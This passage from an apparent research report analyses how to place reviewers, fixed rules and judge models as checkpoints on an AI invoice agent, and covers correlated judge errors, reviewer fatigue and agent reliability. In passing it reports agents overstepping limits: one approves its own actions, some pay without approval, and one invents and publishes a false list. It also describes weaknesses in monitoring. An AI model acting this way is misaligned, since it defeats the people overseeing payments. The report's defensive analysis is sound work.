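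Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms when faults are rare. If one invoice in 20,000 were forged, and a judge model caught 89% of forged invoices and stopped 0.4% of good ones, the company would get about 90 false alarms for each real one. A stopped invoice would be much more likely to be forged than a random one, but the reviewer could still get used to dismissing alarms.

### Fixed rules

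A program can compare each payment with a verified list without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Doshi and colleagues, who studied the calendar agent, prefer such rules to judge models because a persistent attacker may need only one success. A judge model that stops most attacks may still let one through, whereas a rule can prevent any from succeeding in the flows it covers.

A rule-based check misses any error its rule doesn't cover. A check on the amount won't catch a payment to the wrong account, and a list of allowed accounts won't catch a payment for goods that never arrived. Wang and colleagues cite a system that uses a language model to write safety rules and misses nearly 30% of the necessary ones. People also write rules that are too broad. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without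 a prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python script, which could do almost anything.

Software may also have to interpret a word in a rule. To enforce "never delete anything", it must know which tools delete things. Yan had a language model sort tools into such categories by their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

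Hossain and colleagues built a rule-based monitor, which uses no language model, for the problem of the auditor's file. It records which sources each file came from and checks outgoing data against the user's restriction. In 120 test cases with a violation, it flagged 107, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. It raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. Each check took about 24 milliseconds.

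These results are good, but the researchers wrote the test cases from scripts, and the monitor depends on complete records. It caught 69 of 80 violations that involved earlier steps when it had full records, but only 51 when it had partial ones. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning that a file is sensitive can't replace a check against what the user specifically prohibited.

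### What a reviewer has to see

Human reviewers and automated checkers can both miss a fault because they can't see the evidence. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a checker needs both the rule and the facts about the target. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, not its owner. Judge models given the rule but no other information missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations. When they could also read the earlier tool results, which showed the owner, they missed 4%. Without the rule, the extra information didn't reduce misses overall.

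For the invoice agent, each fault requires different evidence:

| Fault | What the reviewer has to see | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the amount | The original invoice beside the extracted amount | The supplier's email |
| A forged email planted a false account | The account number as the supplier reads it out | A call to the number already on file |
| The agent is paying twice | Past payments to this supplier, including pending ones | The payment system |
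| The goods never arrived | A delivery record for this order | The warehouse |
| The confirmation email contains confidential data | The full text, the recipient, and the records the agent read | The email tool and the agent's log |

An approval screen that shows the invoice, the order and the supplier record gives a reviewer enough information to catch the first fault, but it doesn't help catch most of the others.

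### Remedies that researchers have tested

There is only weak evidence that asking people less often, the most popular remedy, improves detection. For a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 54% of those seven, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action, though fewer prompts did save time. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to build up.

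A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

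More evidence supports giving reviewers better context. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions with the plain prompt. They approved 32.5% with a screen that added the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. Another screen connected the same facts in one statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. With this screen, volunteers approved 24% of unsafe actions, though the improvement from 32.5% could be chance. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers who saw it refused more legitimate actions than those with the plain prompt.

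Context can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their final accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. That would help with deleted files, but it could mislead a clerk at step 4, where the change itself is reversible.

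No study here directly tests whether seeded faults keep reviewers alert over weeks or months. The nearest evidence is from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. They fixed only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That second group included just six people, but if the pattern is real, alertness fades very quickly. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice might explain some of that.

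This suggests seeding faults often and telling reviewers the result straight away. In the invoice example, a clerk checks about 100 account changes a month, and one in 200 is a forgery. Adding five seeded forgeries a month would raise that to about one in 19. At ten minutes each, the five extra calls would take less than an hour. Reaching the same rate among the 10,000 monthly payments would take over 500 invented payments, so seeding suits checkpoints with few cases.

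### Choosing a checker for each invoice hazard

| Hazard | Most suitable checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email changes a supplier's account | A clerk who phones the supplier | The evidence is outside the workflow, and there are only about five calls a day |
| A payment goes to an unverified account | A fixed rule | The program can compare every payment exactly |
| The amount is wrong | A fixed rule, with a clerk for unreadable scans | Most errors disagree with the order or the delivery record |
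| The company pays twice | A fixed rule | Nobody can remember 10,000 past invoice numbers |
| The goods never arrived | A fixed rule, or for services the manager who ordered them | The rule needs a delivery record, and only the manager knows whether a consultant did the work |
| A freely written email reveals confidential data | A judge model that has the sender's restrictions in writing | The meaning of the text matters, and there are too many emails for a person to read closely |
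| The agent does something nobody foresaw | A judge model that can pass doubtful cases to a person | No rule describes it |

The clerk's job is to get new evidence, not to review the agent's work. A judge model would be a bad choice for catching the forged email because it would probably treat the email as real too. The company also shouldn't have a person check all 10,000 payments, because prompts would be frequent and faults rare.

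A duplicate check that looks for exact matches will miss an invoice that a supplier sends first as "INV-0071" and later as "71". The company could have the program ignore prefixes and leading zeros, or have a judge model compare invoices with the same supplier and amount. The judge would examine perhaps a few dozen pairs a month instead of every payment, and a clerk could review the pairs it flags.

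Before choosing a judge model for the last two hazards, the company should write down what the agent may do. The rules should be specific enough to check, such as "Send confirmations only to the supplier's registered contact, and mention no other supplier." A judge told only to "be careful with confidential information" has to guess what is allowed, as the checkers in Yang and colleagues' experiment did.

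## Combining checkpoints under a limited review budget

Two steps can both be critical control points if a hazard must be controlled at both. But the decision tree doesn't show how much protection the two checks give together, or whether the second is worth adding. Chemical engineers have a method for answering the first question, and manufacturing researchers have studied the second since the 1960s.

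### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with one accident scenario, usually from a process hazard analysis. CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, dates the method to the 1990s, when companies wanted a simpler way to estimate risk. The team estimates how often the cause of the accident occurs. It then gives each safeguard a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard doesn't work when needed. For a checkpoint, this is the miss rate. If the safeguards have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, then

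frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × …

The team compares the answer with a frequency the company has decided to tolerate. Most of the inputs are accurate only to about a factor of ten.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through the example of an overflowing fuel tank, the kind of accident that caused the 2005 Buncefield explosion in the UK. One possible cause is someone opening the valves to the wrong tank. Chambers assumes this happens once in 200 fills, or once every four years. An alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic shut-off each fail one time in ten. After allowing for ignition and the weather, this cause leads to about six explosions per million years.

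Four other causes bring the total to about 22 per million years, but the target is 0.1 per million years. The site therefore needs another safeguard that fails at most once in 219 times. A team that considered only the worst single cause would have accepted a safeguard that fails once in 60 times.

The company with the invoice agent could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, forged emails got past the phone calls 0.3 times a year, and the company would accept 0.5 fraudulent payments a year. Suppose that dishonest employees and criminals who take over a supplier's real mailbox each cause another 0.15. Each route is acceptable alone, but together they cause 0.6 fraudulent payments a year, which is more than the company would accept.

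### Tests of independence

A team may multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* sets out what a safeguard must be independent of to count as a separate layer. The table lists the main tests as questions, with examples that fail each one.

| Question | Chemical plant | Invoice agent |
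|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard depend on whatever caused the problem? | The operator who made the mistake is also the one who must notice it | A program compares the payment with the supplier record that the forged email changed |
| Does it share a part with another safeguard? | Two pressure sensors use the same pipe connection, which can clog | A phone call and a letter both use contact details from the supplier record |
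| Could the same conditions make both fail? | Someone miscalibrates both sensors | Two clerks both rush on the last day of the financial year |

A safeguard can be independent of one cause of failure but not another. In Chambers' example, the tank can also overflow because its level gauge sticks. The alarm relies on that gauge, so Chambers gives the alarm no credit for this cause but full credit when someone opens the wrong valves.

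When two safeguards are dependent, the team credits only one. Primatech gives the example of an emergency vent that fails one time in 100 and a relief valve that fails one time in 1,000. If they are independent, both fail together one time in 100,000. If they aren't, the cautious choice is to credit only the vent, at one in 100. CCPS looks for seven attributes in a layer, including independence and access security. Magentic-UI's agent showed the need for access security when it logged in and approved its own actions.

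### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose 50 of the agent's 10,000 monthly payments are faulty. A check that catches 90% of them leaves five. A second check with the same catch rate leaves an average of 0.5 if it is independent of the first.

Crediting only one of two dependent checks is simple but often too harsh, because dependent checks still catch some of each other's misses. Engineers usually handle this with the beta factor, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines as the fraction of an item's failures that come from a shared cause. If each check has a miss rate *q* and a beta factor *β*, then

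chance that both miss = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers coincidental misses. If *q* is 10% and *β* is 20%, 2.6% of the faults get past both checks, which leaves about 1.3 faulty payments instead of 0.5.

| Number of checks | Faulty payments left if the checks are independent | Faulty payments left if 20% of misses have a shared cause |
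|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 1.002 |

Shared causes keep the number left from falling below one, however many checks the company adds. Removing half the shared causes would leave about 0.8 with only two checks, which is better than adding a third and fourth. The formula somewhat overstates the number left for three or more checks, because it assumes that a shared cause makes all of them fail at once.

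Rausand recommends finding shared causes by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, includes a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating *β*. The checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, so 20% would be high for sensors but is probably low for two language models.

### How far language models share errors

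*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

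For two checks with miss rate *q* and error correlation *ρ*,

chance that both miss = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two models each missed 10% of faulty payments and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, 6% would get past both, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 59%. Out of 50 faulty payments, five would get past the first check and three would get past both. This estimate is only a rough guide, because choosing the better response isn't the same task as checking a payment.

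Adding correlated judges provides little extra information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimate that *n* judges provide as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between judges. Their main group of ten judges, five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models were equivalent to 1.4. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8.

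Some of the correlation may come from errors in the benchmark. If its reference answer is wrong, three good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors 5% of the time, their measured correlation would be about 0.33. The researchers tested the effect of random labelling errors, but on the ten weaker judges, whose frequent real errors would hide it. They also adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the small models, which hardly changed the correlation between frontier models on this benchmark. So the true correlation could well be lower than 0.56, though probably not close to zero.

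Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. In the same experiments, frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. If a small model missed 34% of faulty payments, adding it to a frontier model would leave about 2.2 undetected, fewer than the three left by adding a second frontier model. But if it also stopped 34% of good payments, the clerks would have nearly 3,400 false alarms a month.

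Switching to another kind of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other improved results only slightly.

A company should count two models that read the same evidence as one layer until it has tested them together. It can give both models the same seeded faults and check how many of the first model's misses the second one catches. If each model normally catches 90% of faults, the first would miss about 30 out of 300. The two are close to independent if the second catches 27 of those 30, but they share most of their misses if it catches only 12. Testing the second model separately on new faults wouldn't distinguish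 these cases, because its catch rate would be 90% in both.

The company can't learn this from how often the models agree on ordinary cases. In one experiment, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim changed the reference answers so that a subgroup of judges often failed together. The measured correlation across the whole group fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

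Different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, is a better source of independence than a different model.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of cases that are faulty, *c* the share of faults the check catches, and *L* the average loss from a fault that gets through. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one case, *f* the false-alarm rate and *k* the cost of handling each false alarm. The check saves money if

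*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *f* × *k*

Suppose 0.5% of payments are faulty, each fault costs $4,000, and the check catches 80% of faults. The check saves an average of $16 per payment. If a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends five minutes on each payment, and 1% of payments cause a false alarm that takes half an hour, the check costs $3.53 per payment, so it is easily worthwhile.

Suppose a program already catches 90% of the faults. Only 0.05% of the payments that reach the clerk are then faulty, so the same review is worth $1.60, less than it costs. This value is based on the clerk and the program making independent errors. If the clerk could catch only 40% of what the program missed, the review would be worth $0.80.

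The company would therefore get the wrong answer if it judged each step separately. The two checks together save $19.60 of the $20 that faults cost per payment. The program alone saves $18 and the clerk alone saves $16, so adding their separate savings would overstate the total as $34.

Adding another check can also change the best use of a clerk's time. The table uses the earlier figures for the phone calls (100 ten-minute calls a month, one forgery in 200 and a 95% catch rate) and a cost of $4,000 per forgery.

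| Use of the clerk's time | Hours a month | Loss prevented per hour, without the program | Loss prevented per hour, with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every payment | 833 | $192 | $19 |
| Phone suppliers about new accounts | 17 | $114 | $114 |

Reviewing payments is a better use of an hour than making the phone calls, unless the company uses the program. The phone calls then become the better use, because the program compares amounts and invoice numbers and can't detect a forged email. The company should recalculate the value of the other checks each time it adds one.

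Choosing which cases to check also makes each call more valuable. A call about a new account is worth $19 and costs $6.67. If the clerks phoned suppliers about all 10,000 invoices, only one call in 20,000 on average would involve a forgery, and each call would be worth 19 cents.

The cost condition works best for frequent faults with moderate losses. An average loss of $4,000 can include a rare payment large enough to bankrupt the company. A company that counts only its own money would also leave out losses to others, such as a supplier whose prices the agent reveals to a competitor. A sensible compromise is to use HACCP to decide which hazards the company must control, and the cost condition to choose between adequate controls or decide whether to add another.

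### Inspecting everything or nothing

Factories face a similar choice when a product passes through several stages that can each add defects. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, looked for the cheapest plan for where to inspect and what share of items to inspect. They proved that the cheapest plan is always at an extreme point, which in the simplest case means inspecting either every item or none at each stage.

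The invoice example shows why reviewing half the payments would never be best. Reviewing one payment gains $16 and costs $3.53, for a profit of $12.47. The profit is the same for every payment, so the company should review them all. If each review gained only $1.60, the company would lose $1.93 each time and should review none.

With several stages, the profit from inspecting at one stage depends on what the others catch. But if the company holds the other stages fixed, the total cost changes linearly with the share it inspects at that stage, so either 0% or 100% inspection there minimizes the cost. A workflow of seven steps with one possible check each therefore has only 2⁷, or 128, plans to compare. Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, which solves such problems one stage at a time, but a computer can now try all 128 plans.

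*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) later reached the same all-or-nothing answer for items made in batches, under certain conditions. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (1972) extended the result to branching production lines for a certain class of cost functions.

Early models generally assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst (1974) dropped this assumption in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*. They found that the best policy was still usually, though not always, to inspect only above some threshold.

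An office that uses agents may break some of the other assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| There are enough reviewers | The clerks have 500 hours, but a full review takes 833 | Review only some payments. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* covers limited effort |
| Each extra review catches as much as the last | Clerks get tired and start approving without reading | Stop before the catch rate falls too far |
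| The company knows the fault rate | An update makes the agent worse | Keep a small random sample to detect changes |
| All cases look equally risky | Some invoices have a new account number or an unusual amount | Make a separate all-or-nothing choice for each group |

Fatigue can reverse the result. Suppose the clerks catch 80% of faults when they review 2,000 payments a month but only 20% when they review all 10,000. The smaller review prevents $32,000 of losses and costs about $7,000. The larger one prevents $40,000 but costs about $35,000. A manager who looked only at the losses prevented would choose the larger review, although its net benefit is about $5,000, compared with about $25,000 for the smaller one.

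### Choosing which agent steps to verify

Few researchers have studied how to divide a budget for checks among an agent's steps. The most direct attempt is *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers ran workflows normally, then damaged one step at a time by changing its instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output with a faulty one. They reran everything after that step and measured how much worse the final answer became. This method aims to show how far the damage spreads, whereas seeding faults tests a checkpoint.

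Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected errors in the middle, unless the faulty step combined many inputs. The researchers therefore proposed checking the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this rule gave more accurate final answers than random or evenly spaced checks.

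The full system, which also chose the kind of check for each step, raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks. This choice matters because a single check cost up to 53 times as much as the unchecked step, and the more expensive checks weren't always more accurate.

But this rule would put checks in the wrong places on the invoice agent. A company with money for two checks would review the confirmation email at step 7 and the incoming email at step 1. The HACCP decision tree puts the checks at steps 4 and 6, where the agent changes the bank account and releases the money. The rule comes from reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, where only the final answer matters, but an invoice agent can do harm before it finishes. The experiments also used small models, and a stronger model might correct its own errors more or less often at different steps.

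The method is more useful to the company than the rule. The company could insert faults at each step in a test copy of its systems and measure the money lost instead of the accuracy of the final answer. It would then multiply each loss by how often that step fails in practice. Ro and colleagues leave this frequency out of their ranking, but a step whose failures do great damage may not deserve a check if it almost never fails.

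Their system also saves time by letting later steps run while a check is in progress. If the check fails, the software discards the later work and restarts from the corrected step. This is fine for drafting a document, but the company shouldn't use it at step 6, because the software can't undo a payment that has reached the bank.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which one agent hands work to another and the check shares a budget with the work. In this model, a good check can make the result worse because it leaves the agent less budget for the task. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares ways to check the simulated websites that developers use to train agents. With nearly the same budget as a single general checker, targeted checks raised the share of tasks that an agent could complete from 70.4% to 87.4%. This is some evidence that the placement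 of checks matters as well as the amount spent on them, though not for agents doing live work.

### Assigning human readers by risk score

The best test of dividing human attention by risk comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

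| Result | AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also gives the figures in the first row. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. With this smaller workload, the AI group had a lower miss rate and the same false-alarm rate.

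The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning readers by risk, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. A third group, with risk scores but no marks, could have separated the two effects. The AI may also share fewer errors with a radiologist than a second radiologist would, which would make it a more independent check, but Gommers and colleagues don't report testing this.

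The higher catch rate may also overstate the benefit of using AI, because some of the extra cancers might have been caught at the next screening or never have caused harm. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Still, most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

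Even so, the result is encouraging for human review of rare faults. Fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, which is close to the rate of faulty payments in the example. Two radiologists without AI still caught about three-quarters of the cancers. People who approved an agent's actions in the experiments described earlier often did worse, although the faults were much more common. Radiologists have years of training and their task is to look for cancer, whereas someone who approves a coding agent's commands mostly wants to get on with the work.

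A company could copy the trial's design if it had a good enough risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the trial's version of the AI on older mammograms, and 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a score of 10. Suppose a score put 87% of the faulty payments in the riskiest tenth of invoices. With the earlier costs, a clerk's review would be worth about $139 for each of those 1,000 invoices and $2.31 for each of the others. A review costs $3.53, so the clerk should review all of the first group and leave the others to automatic checks and a small random sample.

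But a risk score can miss the same cases that reviewers miss. Only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had received a score of 10, compared with 87% of those that radiologists found. Some of these cancers may have been too small to see at the time, which would explain part of the gap. A scoring model for invoices could likewise give a forged email its lowest score, so the company should still phone to confirm every new bank account.

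## Agents that vary, change and respond to checks

Once a dairy has shown that heating its milk to 72 °C for 15 seconds kills the bacteria, it can rely on that result for years, because the pasteuriser treats every litre in almost the same way and the bacteria don't react to where the thermometer is. An agent, by contrast, may handle the same invoice differently on two runs, and a developer may replace the model inside it. Criminals can adapt to the checks on it, and so can the agent if its training rewards passing them.

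### Success on every run

Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If each run succeeds with probability *ρ*, independently of the others, then

pass^k = *ρ*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If it processes the same kind of invoice from a supplier every month, it will more likely than not get at least one wrong within eight months.

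A measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is almost 100%. This measure suits a programmer who can test eight versions and keep one that works, but not a task like paying an invoice, which the agent has to get right the first time.

Three studies ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks. In half of them, the agent worked with a simulated bank employee who could approve actions and change instructions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 150 programming tasks.

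| Study and model | Runs per task | Average success per run | Tasks passed on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupawalla, GPT-6.1 Sol, no employee | 8 | 55% | 32% |
| Rupawalla, Gemini 4 Argon, no employee | 8 | 39% | 0% |
| Rupawalla, Claude Opus 5.5, with employee | 8 | 44% | 8% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 67% | 48% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57% | 18% |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 68% | 51% |

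If GPT-6.1 Sol had a 55% chance of passing each run on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 1% of tasks. It did so on 32%, because some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible. The programming agent's results were similarly uneven, with all eight runs passed on 77 tasks, none on 28, and mixed results on only 45. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore recommend estimating pass^k for each task and then averaging, because raising the overall average to the power *k* gives a different number.

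A company can use this before launch by running its agent several times on saved invoices. The agent will handle some kinds of invoice correctly every time, and the company can largely leave those alone. It will get other kinds wrong every time, so a second run won't catch the error. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agents deducted a fee from a customer's refund and then charged the fee again in 27 of 32 attempts, so two runs would usually have matched. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also found one group of tasks on which most agents never got every decision right three times in a row.

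The remaining invoices vary, and for them the path can matter as much as the result. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, Gemini 4 Argon saw that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although only $43,650 had approval. On another run of the same task, it waited. Across nine tasks that required approval, agents paid without it or paid the wrong amount in 41 of the 255 attempts that reached a payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of path from consistency of outcome and notes that varying sequences of actions make compliance harder to audit. A team can't rely on a checkpoint that the agent sometimes skips, so ordinary code has to enforce it.

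### Fifty steps in a row

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the time. This is a useful warning about long tasks, but it is not a reliable estimate of the success rate, because an agent's mistakes are not independent and it sometimes repairs them.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 human-labeled agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step but 40% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. Because the mistakes cluster, about 22% of 50-step runs would contain none, compared with about 9% if mistakes were independent.

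An error message is therefore a reasonable trigger for a check. The invoice agent could pause for a clerk whenever a tool rejects its input, though the clerk would often find nothing to do. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 errors that occurred in failed runs but did not decide the outcome, and found that the agents later repaired 62% of them.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they made a mistake, compared with 19% for agents that operated a computer terminal. They attribute the difference to the many failing tests and error messages that software tasks produce. The invoice agent gets such feedback on only some of its mistakes. The bank rejects an account number that is one digit short, so the agent can try again, but nothing rejects a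 valid account that belongs to a criminal.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Most studies find that the decisive error in a failed run comes well before anyone could see that the run had failed. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check labels for 1,184 failed coding runs by models from 2025. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 95 failed runs, mostly on research questions.

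| Study | Position of the decisive or original error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | By step 7 in half of the runs | Half are beyond recovery by about step 12 and show visible evidence by about step 16 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | A median of 18% of the way through | The failure appears a median of 5.5 steps later |
| Shen and colleagues | A median of 28% of the way through | Success becomes very unlikely a median of six steps later |
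| Qi and colleagues | Often in the middle or later | Not measured |

The delay can be much longer. In an example from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent had to list a person's recurring charges. At step 14 it looked only at the investments page of a banking app. It then invented a list of subscriptions, saved it in a memo and published the result. The error first became identifiable at step 64, when the post was already public and a repair could only correct it afterwards. A false account in a supplier record could spread in the same way.

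The final step is a particularly bad place to look for signs of failure, because it looked correct in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

Qi and colleagues got a different result because their agents spent a long time talking to customers or reading code before making any important decision. The same could be true of an invoice agent, which reads for three steps before it changes anything.

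All of these positions are uncertain, because a reader who labels a failed run knows how it ended. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting the agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measuring how often it went on to succeed. They also asked four judge models to find the first mistake in each run. At about two-thirds of the steps the judges chose, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only seven of the judges' 188 answers named the step where it fell most. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so no single step was responsible for most of the failure. *TrajAudit* (2026), which describes an automated diagnosis tool, reports that the tool often picks the step where a flawed plan becomes visible instead of the step where the agent adopted it.

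Checkpoints should not necessarily come early, because the step where an error enters is often not the step where someone can control it, as with the forged email. In Shen and colleagues' runs, 81% of the most damaging steps were reads, which also made up 75% of all steps. A reviewer can seldom tell from a read that the agent has drawn the wrong conclusion.

Early checks are still useful where they are easy to run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) argues for adding one wherever such a consistency test exists, because monitoring only finished tasks finds failures too late. For the invoice agent, that supports keeping the match at step 3 as an ordinary control point. The check before payment then needs evidence that an early error could not have altered. Such evidence often exists. In 72% of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled, something in the record contradicted the error before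 the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They estimate that an independent judge who read this evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, though they did not test this estimate by rerunning the agents.

### Control charts

Food processes vary too. Raw milk contains more bacteria in some weeks than others, oven temperatures drift, and workers cut chicken into uneven pieces. HACCP allows this variation as long as every unit meets the critical limit. Similarly, the program at step 6 can compare each payment with the verified list however the agent prepared it, provided no payment can reach the bank by another route.

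To tell ordinary variation from a real change, factories use control charts, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. The factory works out how much a measurement normally varies and marks limits on a chart. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. For a share of faulty items, with average *p* and samples of *n*, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

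Suppose clerks normally correct 2% of the fields the agent extracts, counting one key field on each of 500 invoices a day. The upper limit is 3.9% and the lower limit is 0.1%. A week might look like this:

| Day | Corrections in 500 invoices | Share | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 1.6% | No |
| Tuesday | 13 | 2.6% | No |
| Wednesday | 18 | 3.6% | No |
| Thursday | 11 | 2.2% | No |
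| Friday | 21 | 4.2% | Yes |

Wednesday had nearly twice the usual number of corrections, but a steady process produces such a day now and then. A manager who rewrote the agent's prompt in response might make it worse. Friday is worth investigating, since a steady process would reach 20 corrections only about once in 300 working days.

If the true rate doubled to 4%, the chart would signal in about two days on average. If it rose only to 2.5%, a signal would take about seven weeks. The chart also averages over all suppliers. An update that ruined every invoice from a supplier who sends three a day would hardly move it, so the company should chart important groups separately.

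Control limits are based on a process's own history, so a process can stay within them and still breach a critical limit, which is based on the hazard. For example, an agent that sent 2% of payments to the wrong company every day would stay within its control limits, but that error rate would be unacceptable. Control charts also can't track very rare faults. At a rate of one forgery in 20,000 payments, the company would expect one every 40 working days, and could chart it only if somebody noticed it.

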